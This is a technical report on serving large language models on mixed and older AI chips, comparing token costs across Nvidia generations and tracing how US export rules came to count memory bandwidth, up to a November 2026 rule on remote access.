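When prefill and decode run on separate chips, the prefill chip has to send each request's KV cache to the decode chip. For a DeepSeek-V3-type model and a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the cache is 0.57 GB. A 400-gigabit network link carries 50 GB a second, so the transfer takes about 11 milliseconds, compared with about half a second for an H20 server to process the same prompt at Ant Group's measured rate.

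| Model and prompt | Cache (GB) | Over 400 Gb/s (ms) | Over 100 Gb/s (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 type, 8,192 tokens | 0.57 | 11 | 46 |
| Qwen3-32B, about 8,000 tokens, BF16 | 2 | 40 | 160 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one million tokens | 7 | 140 | 560 |
| GPT-3, about 4,000 tokens, FP16 | 19.3 | 390 | 1,540 |

The GPT-3 size comes from Patel and Singh, who estimate that DeepSeek's compression method shrinks the cache to about a tenth. Without compression, moving the cache over an old cluster's network could take longer than reading the prompt. With it, even the cache for a million-token conversation crosses a 100-gigabit link in about half a second, a small fraction of the time H20 servers need to read the conversation. An older fleet's network is therefore rarely an obstacle to splitting the phases of DeepSeek's models.

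The user does not have to wait for the whole transfer either, because prefill finishes one layer at a time and the chip can send each layer's cache while it works on later layers. Wei and colleagues found that this overlap saved little time for a single request, because the transfer was short compared with prefill. It helped more under steady load, because the transfer for one request overlapped with prefill for the next.

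A harder problem is that A100s are fastest in 16-bit formats, H100s in FP8 and B200s in FP4, so the prefill chip may produce a cache that the decode chip can't read directly. Converting the cache from 8 to 16 bits before sending it doubles the amount of data. Wei and colleagues instead send the 8-bit cache and convert it on the decode chip while attention reads it. This takes about 1.5 milliseconds per request, compared with 72 for a simple conversion, and slows decode by less than 1%.

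### Cheap prefill chips with an A100

Wei and colleagues tested this design with a system called HMA-Serve. It paired one 80 GB A100 for decode with four Tenstorrent p150 accelerators for prefill, connected by a 100-gigabit network. The p150 uses GDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in graphics cards.

They compared it with two A100s, one for each phase. They measured the highest request rate at which at least 90% of requests met limits on both the wait for the first token and the time per later token. They set each limit at five times the two-A100 system's time when it was otherwise idle.

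| Qwen3 model | Prompt and answer (tokens) | Request rate relative to two A100s | Rate per unit of hardware cost, relative to two A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 512 and 512 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 8B | 1,024 and 384 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 14B | 2,048 and 256 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 32B | 4,096 and 64 | 1.85 | 3.0 |

The cost column assumes that a p150 costs a twelfth as much as an A100. The mixed system then costs as much as 1.33 A100s instead of two, which would raise its advantage on the 32B model from 1.85 to 2.8, slightly below the published 3.0.

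The gains are large where prompts are long compared with answers, but they come partly from the choice of comparison system, two A100s with fixed roles. That setup handles 4,096-token prompts and 64-token answers poorly, because the decode chip is mostly idle while requests queue for prefill. An owner of many A100s could assign more of them to prefill. Wei and colleagues also compared HMA-Serve with a setup on the same mixed hardware in which every machine did both phases and each request went wherever it ran best. With a 32-billion-weight model, HMA-Serve handled only 1.1 times as many requests as that setup.

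Peak arithmetic speed also overstates the cheap chips' performance. The four p150s have a combined peak of 2,656 trillion operations a second in their 8-bit format, about 8.5 times the A100's peak in BF16. But on Qwen3-32B, they process prompts of up to about 4,000 tokens only 1.33 to 1.38 times as fast as one A100, and they are slightly slower than the A100 on prompts of 16,000 tokens or more.

Wei and colleagues conclude that 8-bit prefill with 16-bit decode preserves accuracy, while using 8 bits throughout loses some on hard problems. The 32-billion-weight model's results support this, dropping two points on each of two sets of competition maths problems. But the 8-billion-weight model scored higher on one of those sets in 8 bits (75.3%) than in 16 bits (67.8%), so differences of a few points between formats are probably noise.

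### Using old chips for attention only

Mo and colleagues built Hetis to use chips that are too weak to handle a whole phase of inference. Their cluster had four A100s, four RTX 3090s and four P100s, connected by a 100-gigabit network. When the cluster runs a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the A100s and 3090s do all the multiplication by weights and some of the attention. The P100s only do attention during decode. Attention reads the KV cache and needs no weights, so the P100s can use all of their small memory for the cache.

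The system divides each conversation's attention heads among the chips. It predicts each chip's running time from the number of heads and the amount of cache on that chip, then assigns the heads of new requests so that the slowest chip finishes as early as possible. It later moves heads between chips if some conversations grow much longer than others. Splitting by heads needs less network traffic than splitting a conversation's tokens among chips, and with four helper chips it cut communication time by a factor of up to 3.55.

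The tests covered three models of 13 to 70 billion weights, used for chat, code completion and summarizing long documents. Hetis handled up to 2.25 times as many requests as a version of Splitwise on the same cluster, and up to 1.33 times as many as Hexgen, which divides the weights unevenly among chips.

Much of the lead over Splitwise comes from memory, because separate prefill and decode groups each need a full copy of the weights, which leaves less room for the KV cache. Mo and colleagues give the example of an A100 and a 3090 running a 7-billion-parameter model in FP16, where the 3090 has only 10 GB left for the cache. An operator who splits the phases on old chips takes on all of this memory overhead, which grows with the size of the model.

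Mo and colleagues also gave Splitwise an unfavourable layout. Splitwise doesn't specify how to divide a decode group, so they chose a pipeline of 3090s and P100s, in which every answer token passes through the P100s. A layout without the P100s might have done better.

The tests also don't include the four A100s alone, which have 320 GB of memory, 180 GB more than the largest test model needs. The eight older cards together add only 144 GB. In the earlier one-to-one calculation, a P100 adds at most 13% to the output of an A100. Hetis is therefore good evidence about how to use a mixed cluster but weak evidence that the oldest chips are worth keeping.

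The method is also less suited to DeepSeek's models, because splitting their attention heads among chips duplicates the cache and so removes the memory saving that Hetis depends on.

### Separating attention from the experts

A different split runs all the attention in decode on one group of chips and all the expert work on another, because larger batches make the expert work more efficient but not the attention. ByteDance's MegaScale-Infer, which ran on H20s with much smaller models, splits the work this way.

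The drawback is that data has to cross between the groups twice per layer for every token, as *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (Tschand, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) points out. A 61-layer model would need 122 crossings per token, which would take about 4 milliseconds at the 33 microseconds Liu measured for an exchange. Splitting prefill from decode needs only one transfer per request.

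Tschand and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, propose a split with fewer transfers between chips for models with sparse attention. The GPU handles prefill and the step that searches the whole cache for relevant entries. A chip with small but very fast memory does the rest of decode, because the data needed for that work doesn't grow with the conversation. In a test on eight B200s, some altered to imitate such a chip, this split produced 31 to 56% more tokens per joule than the best GPU-only arrangement. The result is for energy rather than speed.

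Their figures also suggest why chips with high memory bandwidth relative to their compute may become more useful as partners for new hardware. Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell, has a ridge point of 758 operations per byte in FP8, against about 590 for the H100, so decode leaves even more of Rubin's arithmetic capacity unused.

### H200s for prefill and H20s for decode

Operators in China may soon have H200s alongside the H20s they already own. The obvious way to combine them is to process prompts on the H200s and generate answers on the H20s. No one seems to have published measurements of this pairing, but the DeepSeek tests on H100s and H20s allow an estimate.

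With 4,000-token prompts and many users, the H100 was 3.05 times as fast as the H20 in both prefill and decode. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but better memory, so it should read prompts at about the same speed as the H100 and write faster. For slow, cheap service, an H200 would therefore replace more H20s in decode than in prefill, so it would be better to use H200s for decode and H20s for prefill, the reverse of the obvious plan.

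The plan makes more sense for users who pay for fast answers. With few users per chip, decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and the 141 GB H20 has as much as the H200. Each H200 would then replace about three H20s in prefill but little more than one in decode.

The gain also depends on the amount of prefill work. With DeepSeek's ratio of ten decode servers to each prefill server, even infinitely fast prefill chips would reduce the number of servers by only 9%. Ant Group's tests, with fresh 4,096-token prompts and 1,536-token answers, needed almost as many servers for prefill as for decode, so the potential saving is much larger.

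Faster prefill also shortens the wait for the first word, whether or not it raises total output. Four H20 servers take 43.7 seconds to process a million-token prompt with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the H200's threefold lead in prefill speed held for prompts this long, four H200 servers would need about 15 seconds. The H20s would then generate the answer at the same speed as before.

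## How much more does a token cost on these chips than on current ones?

With DeepSeek-R1, a token costs about three to four times as much on an H200 as on Nvidia's newest racks, and six to 18 times as much on an H100, depending on how fast each user gets text. The public benchmark behind these figures doesn't include the H20, A100 or V100. Ant Group's reported speeds and Chinese rental prices suggest that a token from an H20 costs about 1.6 times as much as one from an H100 when the chips serve many users slowly, and possibly less when they serve users faster.

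### What goes into the cost of a token

An operator pays for a chip by the hour, so

cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ millions of tokens processed per hour

A chip's hourly cost is its purchase price spread over its working life, plus its share of the network and electricity. IFP assumes that servers make up 71% of a cluster's cost, networking 19% and energy 10%, so the assumed lifetime matters a great deal. Sellers asked 1.22 million yuan each for a bulk order of A100 servers in September 2026, according to *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000* from Shanghai Metals Market, a Chinese price-reporting firm. That is about 34,000 yuan a month per server over three years, or 17,000 over six.

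The number of tokens per hour depends on the speed each user gets. SemiAnalysis measures this trade-off in InferenceX, a public benchmark that it reruns as chips and software change. The table shows H200 results from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Speed per user (tokens/s) | Tokens/s per chip | Cost per million tokens | Users each chip writes for at once |
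|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,388 | $0.24 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 982 | $0.34 | 2.2 |
| 75 | 647 | $0.52 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 249 | $1.36 | 0.3 |

Text that arrives 3.3 times as fast costs 5.7 times as much, because fewer users share the same hourly bill.

These counts include prompt tokens, which make up about eight-ninths of the total. At 50 tokens a second per user, an H200 generates only about 110 output tokens a second. Output tokens cost far more than prompt tokens. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) estimate in *InferenceX v2* that serving DeepSeek-R1 on H200s at about 36 tokens a second per user costs at most $0.23 per million prompt tokens and $2.96 per million output tokens.

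The $0.34 figure also assumes an hourly cost of $1.22, which is what a large cloud company pays to own and run an H200. Renters pay more. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H200 price to $5.40 an hour in October 2026. At that price, the same million tokens cost $1.53.

### What current systems reach

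Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in ordinary eight-chip servers (B200 and B300) and in racks that join 72 chips with NVLink (GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72). SemiAnalysis compares the GB300 rack with the H200 on one page and with the H100 on another. The table's energy per token is calculated from the tokens per megawatt on those pages.

| Older chip | Speed per user (tokens/s) | Tokens/s per chip, older chip | Tokens/s per chip, GB300 | Cost per million, older chip | Cost per million, GB300 | Joules per token, older chip | Joules per token, GB300 |
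|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 57 | 1,302 | 8,552 | $0.26 | $0.075 | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| H200 | 94 | 779 | 5,667 | $0.44 | $0.11 | 1.8 | 0.37 |
| H200 | 130 | 611 | 3,404 | $0.56 | $0.19 | 2.2 | 0.62 |
| H100 | 45 | 739 | 8,703 | $0.44 | $0.074 | 1.9 | 0.24 |
| H100 | 71 | 281 | 7,167 | $1.16 | $0.090 | 4.9 | 0.30 |
| H100 | 97 | 154 | 5,528 | $2.11 | $0.12 | 8.9 | 0.38 |

The H100 falls behind much faster than the H200, although the two have the same processor. Memory capacity is probably the main reason. Eight H100s hold 640 GB, less than the 670 GB of DeepSeek-R1's weights, so the model has to span two servers and use the slow network between them. Eight H200s hold it easily, as would eight of the 141 GB H20s.

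IFP argued in December 2025 that the H200 was nearly as cost-effective as Blackwell chips for most inference. It started from Nvidia's claim of a 30-fold advantage for the GB200, then divided by 2 because the H200 can also use FP4 weights, by 3.5 for better networking and by 2.5 for the H200's lower price, which left a factor of 1.7. For large mixture-of-experts models at normal commercial speeds, IFP's industry contacts expected a penalty of 2.5 to 5 times, and the measured gap of 3.0 to 3.8 times falls within that range. The near-parity claim is less accurate for the largest models, and IFP's range is too low for the H100.

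The cost per token on the eight-chip B300 depends on the settings. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports $0.35 per million tokens at 50 tokens a second per user, almost the same as on the H200. A SemiAnalysis comparison page gives $0.11 for the B300 and $0.21 for the H200 at the same speed. Speculative decoding could explain much of the difference between the two sources. Patel and colleagues found that it cut the GB300's cost from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens at 150 tokens a second per user.

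Nvidia also contributed to much of this evidence, lending the hardware for InferenceX and having its engineers help tune the settings. In its marketing, Nvidia quotes the most favourable results, claiming "up to 50x better performance and 35x lower costs" for Blackwell Ultra, the B300's generation. Patel and colleagues report 9.7 to 65 times more tokens per dollar than Hopper, with the top figure at 116 tokens a second per user, a speed at which few users share a Hopper chip. SemiAnalysis also warns that when a system reads prompts and writes answers on separate groups of chips, some of its cost figures count only one group, which can make such systems look cheaper than they are.

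At slower speeds, the racks' lead is smaller. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP*, written with Nvidia engineers, first reported 2.7 times the H100's decode speed per chip. Three months of software work and a switch to FP4 raised that to 4.8 times, or 13,386 output tokens a second per chip. In the original number formats, the chip reached 9,087 tokens a second, about 3.3 times the H100's speed. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the hourly cost of owning a GB200 at $1.86 and an H100 at $1.17. The rack therefore produces two to three times as many output tokens per dollar at these speeds.

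Software is still widening the gap. Patel and colleagues found that the H200's speed on a single server had not changed in four months, because it was already close to its theoretical limit. Over a similar period, the B200's output doubled at some speeds.

### Why 72 fast links help mixture-of-experts models

When eight chips share DeepSeek-R1, each holds 32 of the 256 experts in a layer. When 64 chips share it, each holds only four.

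According to Patel and colleagues, the wider spread leaves each chip more memory for KV caches and fewer weights to read at every step. Each expert also receives tokens from the users of all 64 chips instead of eight, so each chip does up to eight times as much arithmetic for every byte of expert weights it reads. This uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle during decode.

Splitting a model across more chips adds traffic between them. A chip can typically send 50 to 100 GB a second between servers, and this slow network is why 32 H20s did worse per chip than 16 in Ant Group's large-batch tests. Inside an NVL72 rack, the same traffic can travel at 900 GB a second.

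Comparing the B300 and GB300 isolates this effect, since both use the same generation of chip. SemiAnalysis finds that the GB300 rack produces 1.9 times as many tokens per chip at 73 tokens a second per user and 3.7 times as many at 126. The advantage disappears when there are very few users, because their tokens need few experts and eight chips can handle the work. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues found that the GB200 lost its lead over the B200 at about 130 tokens a second per user. In later InferenceX results in FP4, the GB300 and B300 still cost about the same per token at the fastest setting.

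Dense models gain much less from the fast links, since every token needs every weight. IFP's contacts reported little or no penalty for running dense models or small mixture-of-experts models without those links.

Memory capacity also affects how the racks compare with each other. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72*, also written with Nvidia engineers, the GB300 generated 226 tokens a second per chip with 128,000-token prompts, against 148 for the GB200. LMSYS attributes the difference mainly to memory, because a GB300 chip can hold about 40 such conversations at once and a GB200 chip can hold 24.

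### The H20, A100 and V100

The only Nvidia chips InferenceX covers are those released for Western markets in the past four years, so the costs of the H20, A100 and V100 have to be calculated from rents and from speeds measured elsewhere. The table gives rents in China for eight-chip servers, mostly from Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 prices in the Yangtze River Delta catch up* (October 2026). The last column divides the hourly rent by the chip's memory bandwidth.

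| Chip | Rent per server (yuan a month) | Rent per chip (yuan an hour) | Rent per TB/s of bandwidth (yuan an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 39,000 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| H20 (96 GB) | 42,500 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| H20 (141 GB) | 45,500 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| H800 | 71,250 | 12.4 | 3.7 |
| H100 | 82,500 | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| H200 | 98,000 to 132,000 | 17.0 to 22.9 | 3.5 to 4.8 |

These prices are rough. In Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index*, Shanghai Metals Market's chief analyst for computing power says the market has inconsistent specifications and opaque transaction prices. Some quotes include electricity and others may not. Another Shanghai Metals Market report from October lists the 141 GB H20 at 59,000 yuan a month on a one-year lease, 30% more than the figure in the table.

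The H20 offers by far the cheapest memory bandwidth in China, but whether its tokens are cheap depends on the number of users per chip. In the tests with 4,000-token prompts, the H100 was about three times as fast as the H20 at both reading prompts and generating output, but it costs only 1.9 times as much to rent. Tokens therefore cost about 57% more on the H20, at about 0.99 yuan per million prompt tokens and 2.9 yuan per million output tokens, compared with 0.63 and 1.8 on the H100. With one user per chip, the H100 was only about 1.4 times as fast, so the H20 would be roughly a quarter cheaper. This result is less certain, because the H100s in that test may also have been reading prompts.

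These figures and LMSYS's GB200 results suggest that an H20 token costs roughly three to five times as much as a GB200 token in slow service. This assumes that H20s would rent for about half as much as H100s outside China too.

The A100 rents for slightly less than the H20 and has about the same arithmetic speed but half the bandwidth. Based on these figures, its prompt tokens should cost about the same as the H20's, and its output tokens up to 1.8 times as much. The A100's rental price probably reflects uses other than running very large models, such as training smaller ones in 16-bit formats.

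The best available data for the V100 are the median cloud rents and maximum power figures that IFP collected in 2025. The last two columns are calculated using each chip's datasheet bandwidth.

| Server with eight chips | Rent ($ an hour) | Maximum power (kW) | Rent per TB/s ($ an hour) | Joules per TB read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3.76 | 3.5 | 0.52 | 490 |
| A100 | 11.00 | 6.5 | 0.69 | 410 |
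| H200 | 22.58 | 10.2 | 0.59 | 270 |
| B200 | 35.40 | 14.3 | 0.55 | 220 |
| B300 | 41.24 | 15.1 | 0.64 | 240 |

Rent per unit of bandwidth hardly varies across chips spanning eight years, but the older chips use about twice as much energy to read the same data. For a trillion-weight model, the true cost gap must be wider, because the work is spread over dozens of V100s connected by slow networks.

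There seem to be no published measurements of the H20's energy use per token on large models, but it is possible to estimate an upper limit. Ant Group's R1 system processes about 10,600 tokens a second per H20 server, counting the servers that read prompts. The H20 is a cut-down H200, so its server should draw no more than the H200 server's 10.2 kW. That gives at most about 1 joule per token, up to four times what the GB300 uses, at a third of the GB300's speed per user.

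### A billion tokens on two generations

Suppose an operator needs a billion tokens from DeepSeek-R1 at 57 tokens a second per user, with the InferenceX mix of prompts and answers. Electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| | H200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 213 | 32 |
| Energy (kWh) | 292 | 69 |
| Electricity | $29 | $7 |
| Total cost of ownership | $260 | $75 |

Most of the GB300's $185 saving comes from needing far fewer chip-hours, even though each one costs nearly twice as much. The GB300 also uses 76% less energy, but electricity accounts for only $22 of the saving.

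An owner of H200s has already paid for the chips, so the extra cost of the billion tokens is mainly the $29 of electricity, compared with $75 for the same output from a new rack. Keeping the old chips running is cheaper if there is space and power for them.

This does not hold at every speed. At 45 tokens a second per user, an H100 needs 515 kWh for a billion tokens. That electricity costs $51, less than the $74 it costs to buy and run the rack for the same output. At 71 tokens a second, the H100 needs 1,356 kWh, and the electricity alone costs $136, more than the rack's total of $90.

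### When to keep old chips

Replacing old chips pays sooner when power is scarce. One megawatt runs about 730 H200s or 470 GB300s, and at 57 tokens a second per user the GB300s produce 4.2 times as many tokens. The GB300s cost about $990 an hour more than powering H200s the operator already owns, and they produce 11 billion more tokens an hour. The operator profits from switching if those extra tokens sell for more than about 9 cents per million. Patel and colleagues cite far higher prices for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2026, with one provider charging $1.35 per million prompt tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens. A site with a fixed power supply therefore loses a lot of potential revenue by keeping H200s if it can get GB300 racks.

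In 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. According to the report, most observers had expected Hopper rents to drop sharply as Blackwell chips arrived, and had criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of chips over six years. *Depreciation* (2025), on DSHR's Blog, supported that criticism with the example of bitcoin-mining machines, whose owners spread the cost over five years although more efficient models made them uneconomic after about 16 months.

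Rental prices so far don't support the sceptics' view. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found in October 2026 that every chip it tracked, including the A100, rented for 9 to 143% more than a six-year decline in value would predict. iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, presents the figures as increases since January, with the A100 up only 9%, compared with 54% for the newer H100 and 143% for the H200. It also reports that 32 GB V100 cards have begun to sell at a premium of about $200 because they can still run medium-sized models.

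The size of the increases is uncertain because measures of price differ. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave an hourly price of $2.74 for actual deals and a median advertised price of $3.53.

Chinese sale prices suggest that buyers still expect older chips to have less useful life left. At the September and October prices, rent covers the purchase price of an A100 server in about 31 months, before running costs, compared with about 41 months for an H200 server built from plug-in cards.

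High rents for old chips depend on the shortage continuing, and the next generation of chips could push them down. DataCenterNews reports that Nvidia says its Rubin platform will deliver up to ten times Blackwell's throughput per megawatt on mixture-of-experts models, at a tenth of the cost per token. This is a vendor's forecast, but even a fraction of that gain would make sites with limited power much less willing to keep Hopper chips, let alone A100s.

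## What do export rules measure, and when did they begin to count memory bandwidth?

US chip export rules did not count memory bandwidth for their first two years. BIS first counted it in December 2024, for memory sold separately from a processor. In April 2025 the government extended this to finished chips in a notice to Nvidia about the H20, and in January 2026 BIS published a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB/s. That limit only affects how BIS reviews applications for chips that already need a licence. The published test of whether a chip needs a licence still depends on arithmetic performance, as does the November 2026 rule on renting chips in other countries.

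### October 2022: arithmetic and links

In October 2022, BIS added entry 3A090, for advanced chips, to its list of controlled goods. The entry covered chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions. The link figure excluded traffic to and from "volatile memories", a category that includes HBM, so a chip's memory bandwidth did not count toward the limit.

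The A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s. Only chips that met both were restricted, so Nvidia cut the link speed of the A800 and H800 to 400 GB/s. This let it keep the H800's TPP at 15,832, more than three times the limit.

BIS was concerned with running AI models as well as training them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the October 2023 revision of the rule, describes China as seeking advanced chips for the "development and deployment" of AI models with military uses. Deployment, or running the models, depends heavily on the memory speed that BIS had left out.

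### October 2023: TPP and performance density

The revision took effect on 17 November 2023. BIS removed the link condition and simplified the calculation after complaints that the 2022 rule was too complex. BIS now sorts data-centre chips into two tiers by TPP and performance density (TPP per square millimetre of chip). Only silicon made with the transistor designs used since roughly the 16-nanometre generation counts towards the area. Without a density test, a supplier could sell several small chips that together matched a forbidden one.

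BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the limits, which a chip meets by fitting any row of this table:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

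For China, BIS reviewed licence applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning applicants should expect a refusal. Data-centre chips in the lower tier could qualify for an exception that let the exporter notify BIS before shipping instead of applying for a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, fall outside both tiers if their TPP is under 4,800.

The next table places Nvidia's chips against these limits, using Nvidia's published die areas. The last column has no effect on the result.

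| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Tier | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | none | 900 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | none | 4,000 or 4,800 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | upper | 1,600 or 2,000 |
| H100 and H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | upper | 3,350 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | upper | 4,800 |

The H20 is 32 points, or 1.3%, below the TPP limit of 2,400. Its density is about 9% below the 3.2 threshold for the lower tier. Nvidia kept the density down by using the full-size H100 die with much of its arithmetic disabled. A new die of half the size and the same speed would have had a density of 5.8 and needed either a licence or the notification exception. The density test therefore favoured a large, mostly idle chip over a small, efficient one of the same speed.

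The V100 is below the limits by a wider margin. The A100 exceeds both upper-tier limits by only 4% in TPP and 2% in density.

### December 2024: memory sold on its own

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM itself to the list. The rules took effect on 2 December 2024, with compliance for some items delayed until 31 December. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' summary, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, China's accelerator designers need HBM to build chips that compete with Nvidia's, and the rules aimed to slow both China's advanced AI and its domestic chip industry.

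The new entry, 3A090.c, was the first to use memory bandwidth as a test. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* gives the limit as 2 GB/s per square millimetre. If the 96 GB H20 has six stacks, each delivers about 667 GB/s. A stack of this type covers roughly 120 square millimetres, so its bandwidth density is between 5 and 6 GB/s per square millimetre, well over the limit.

The entry doesn't cover HBM already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. Nvidia could therefore keep shipping H20s with their HBM stacks attached, while a memory maker generally needed a licence to sell the same stacks to a Chinese chip designer. BIS did not yet restrict finished chips for having fast memory.

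### April 2025: the H20 needs a licence

The government closed that gap for the H20 on 9 April 2025, when it notified Nvidia directly that exports to China would require a licence for the H20 and any other Nvidia chip achieving "the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The requirement also covered other countries under a US arms embargo, and companies headquartered in any of them. On 14 April the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia reported the notice on 15 April in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator.

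Unlike the earlier tests, this wording doesn't mention TPP, so a chip with almost no arithmetic capacity but 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth would need a licence. It uses the H20 as the standard instead of giving numbers, and the filing gives no method for calculating the "combination" of memory and link speeds. A notice of this kind binds only the company that receives it, so it left the published list unchanged. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, reported a similar requirement for its MI308 chip.

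According to the filing, the government acted because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. US export rules define a supercomputer as a system that reaches 100 petaFLOP/s in 64-bit or 200 petaFLOP/s in 32-bit calculations within 41,600 cubic feet. At 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second each, about 4,550 H20s would reach the 32-bit threshold. The stated reason was therefore about total arithmetic, although the restriction was worded in terms of memory and links. Neither the reason nor the wording mentions running AI models, which was IFP's main argument when it urged the government to stop H20 shipments that month. BIS may have relied on supercomputers because it already controlled exports for that use and could act without writing a new rule.

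### Summer 2025: sales in return for a payment

In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20, and the government granted some in August. Nvidia said in its next quarterly report that officials expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but that no published regulation required this. Critics doubted that such a payment was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute bars fees for licence applications.

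The payment made a licence cost more but did not change the criteria for needing one. The H20 still needed a licence because of its memory bandwidth, and the published list still had no bandwidth limit for finished chips.

### January 2026: a number for bandwidth

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced the first published bandwidth limit for finished chips. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed license applications for China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" under 6,500 GB/s.

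DRAM is the ordinary type of computer memory, and HBM is one form of it. BIS counts all bandwidth between the processor and its DRAM, whether the memory is in the same package, as HBM is, or elsewhere on the circuit board, as in graphics cards. The only exception is bandwidth to memory that the chip reaches over its external links, if the figure for link bandwidth already includes it. A designer therefore can't get under the limit by moving memory out of the package.

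BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, is well under both limits. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, which is 0.4% under the TPP limit, and that limit appears to have been set to fit the chip. The H100 and A100 are also under both limits, while the B200 and B300, with memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s and a TPP of 36,000 or more, exceed both.

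A chip must be under both the arithmetic and bandwidth limits to avoid the presumption of denial, so too much memory bandwidth can now disqualify it. An H200 with the B300's memory would exceed the bandwidth limit, even if its arithmetic performance were unchanged. There is no limit on memory capacity, but applicants must report it.

The lenient review comes with conditions. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The applicant must certify that:

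- exports will not delay orders from US customers or divert foundry capacity from chips for them;
- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same product;
- the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses;
- the buyer screens its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely, and has physical security in place;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will check the chip's specifications, if necessary on a sample from each batch, before export.

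The cap, set at half of US shipments, is measured in TPP. Using TPP instead of bandwidth makes little difference, because the cap applies to each product separately and every unit of a product has the same ratio of TPP to bandwidth. If BIS had applied a single cap across all products, measuring it in TPP would have favoured chips like the H20, which have high bandwidth relative to their TPP.

The January policy covers only 3A090 chips, and on the published limits the H20 is not one. Its licence requirement comes from the April 2025 notice, so it could face unpublished terms, while the H200, with the same or more bandwidth and 6.7 times the arithmetic performance, has a published route to approval. If the policy did cover the H20, the cap of half of US shipments would allow almost no H20 exports, because Nvidia designed the chip for China and ships few in the US.

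The relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States. A dealer in another country who resells an A100 or H200 to China still faces a presumption of denial. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) that the government raised tariffs at the same time on chips that meet the same performance thresholds. Every batch must be tested in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the country on their way to China, and the tariff can give the government a share of the sales without a tax on exports. Trump had announced a 25% share when he approved H200 sales in December 2025.

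### November 2026: renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one. After the 2022 and 2023 rules, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips, and some of their data centres sold computing time to Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* reports that BIS had long required a licence to ship such chips to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere in the world, and that it repeated this in May 2026 guidance. It was less clear whether the requirement also covered rental.

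BIS (2026) announced an interim rule on remote access on 15 November, which it said was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS filed the rule for public inspection the next day, and it took effect on publication on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026; BIS, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*). Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

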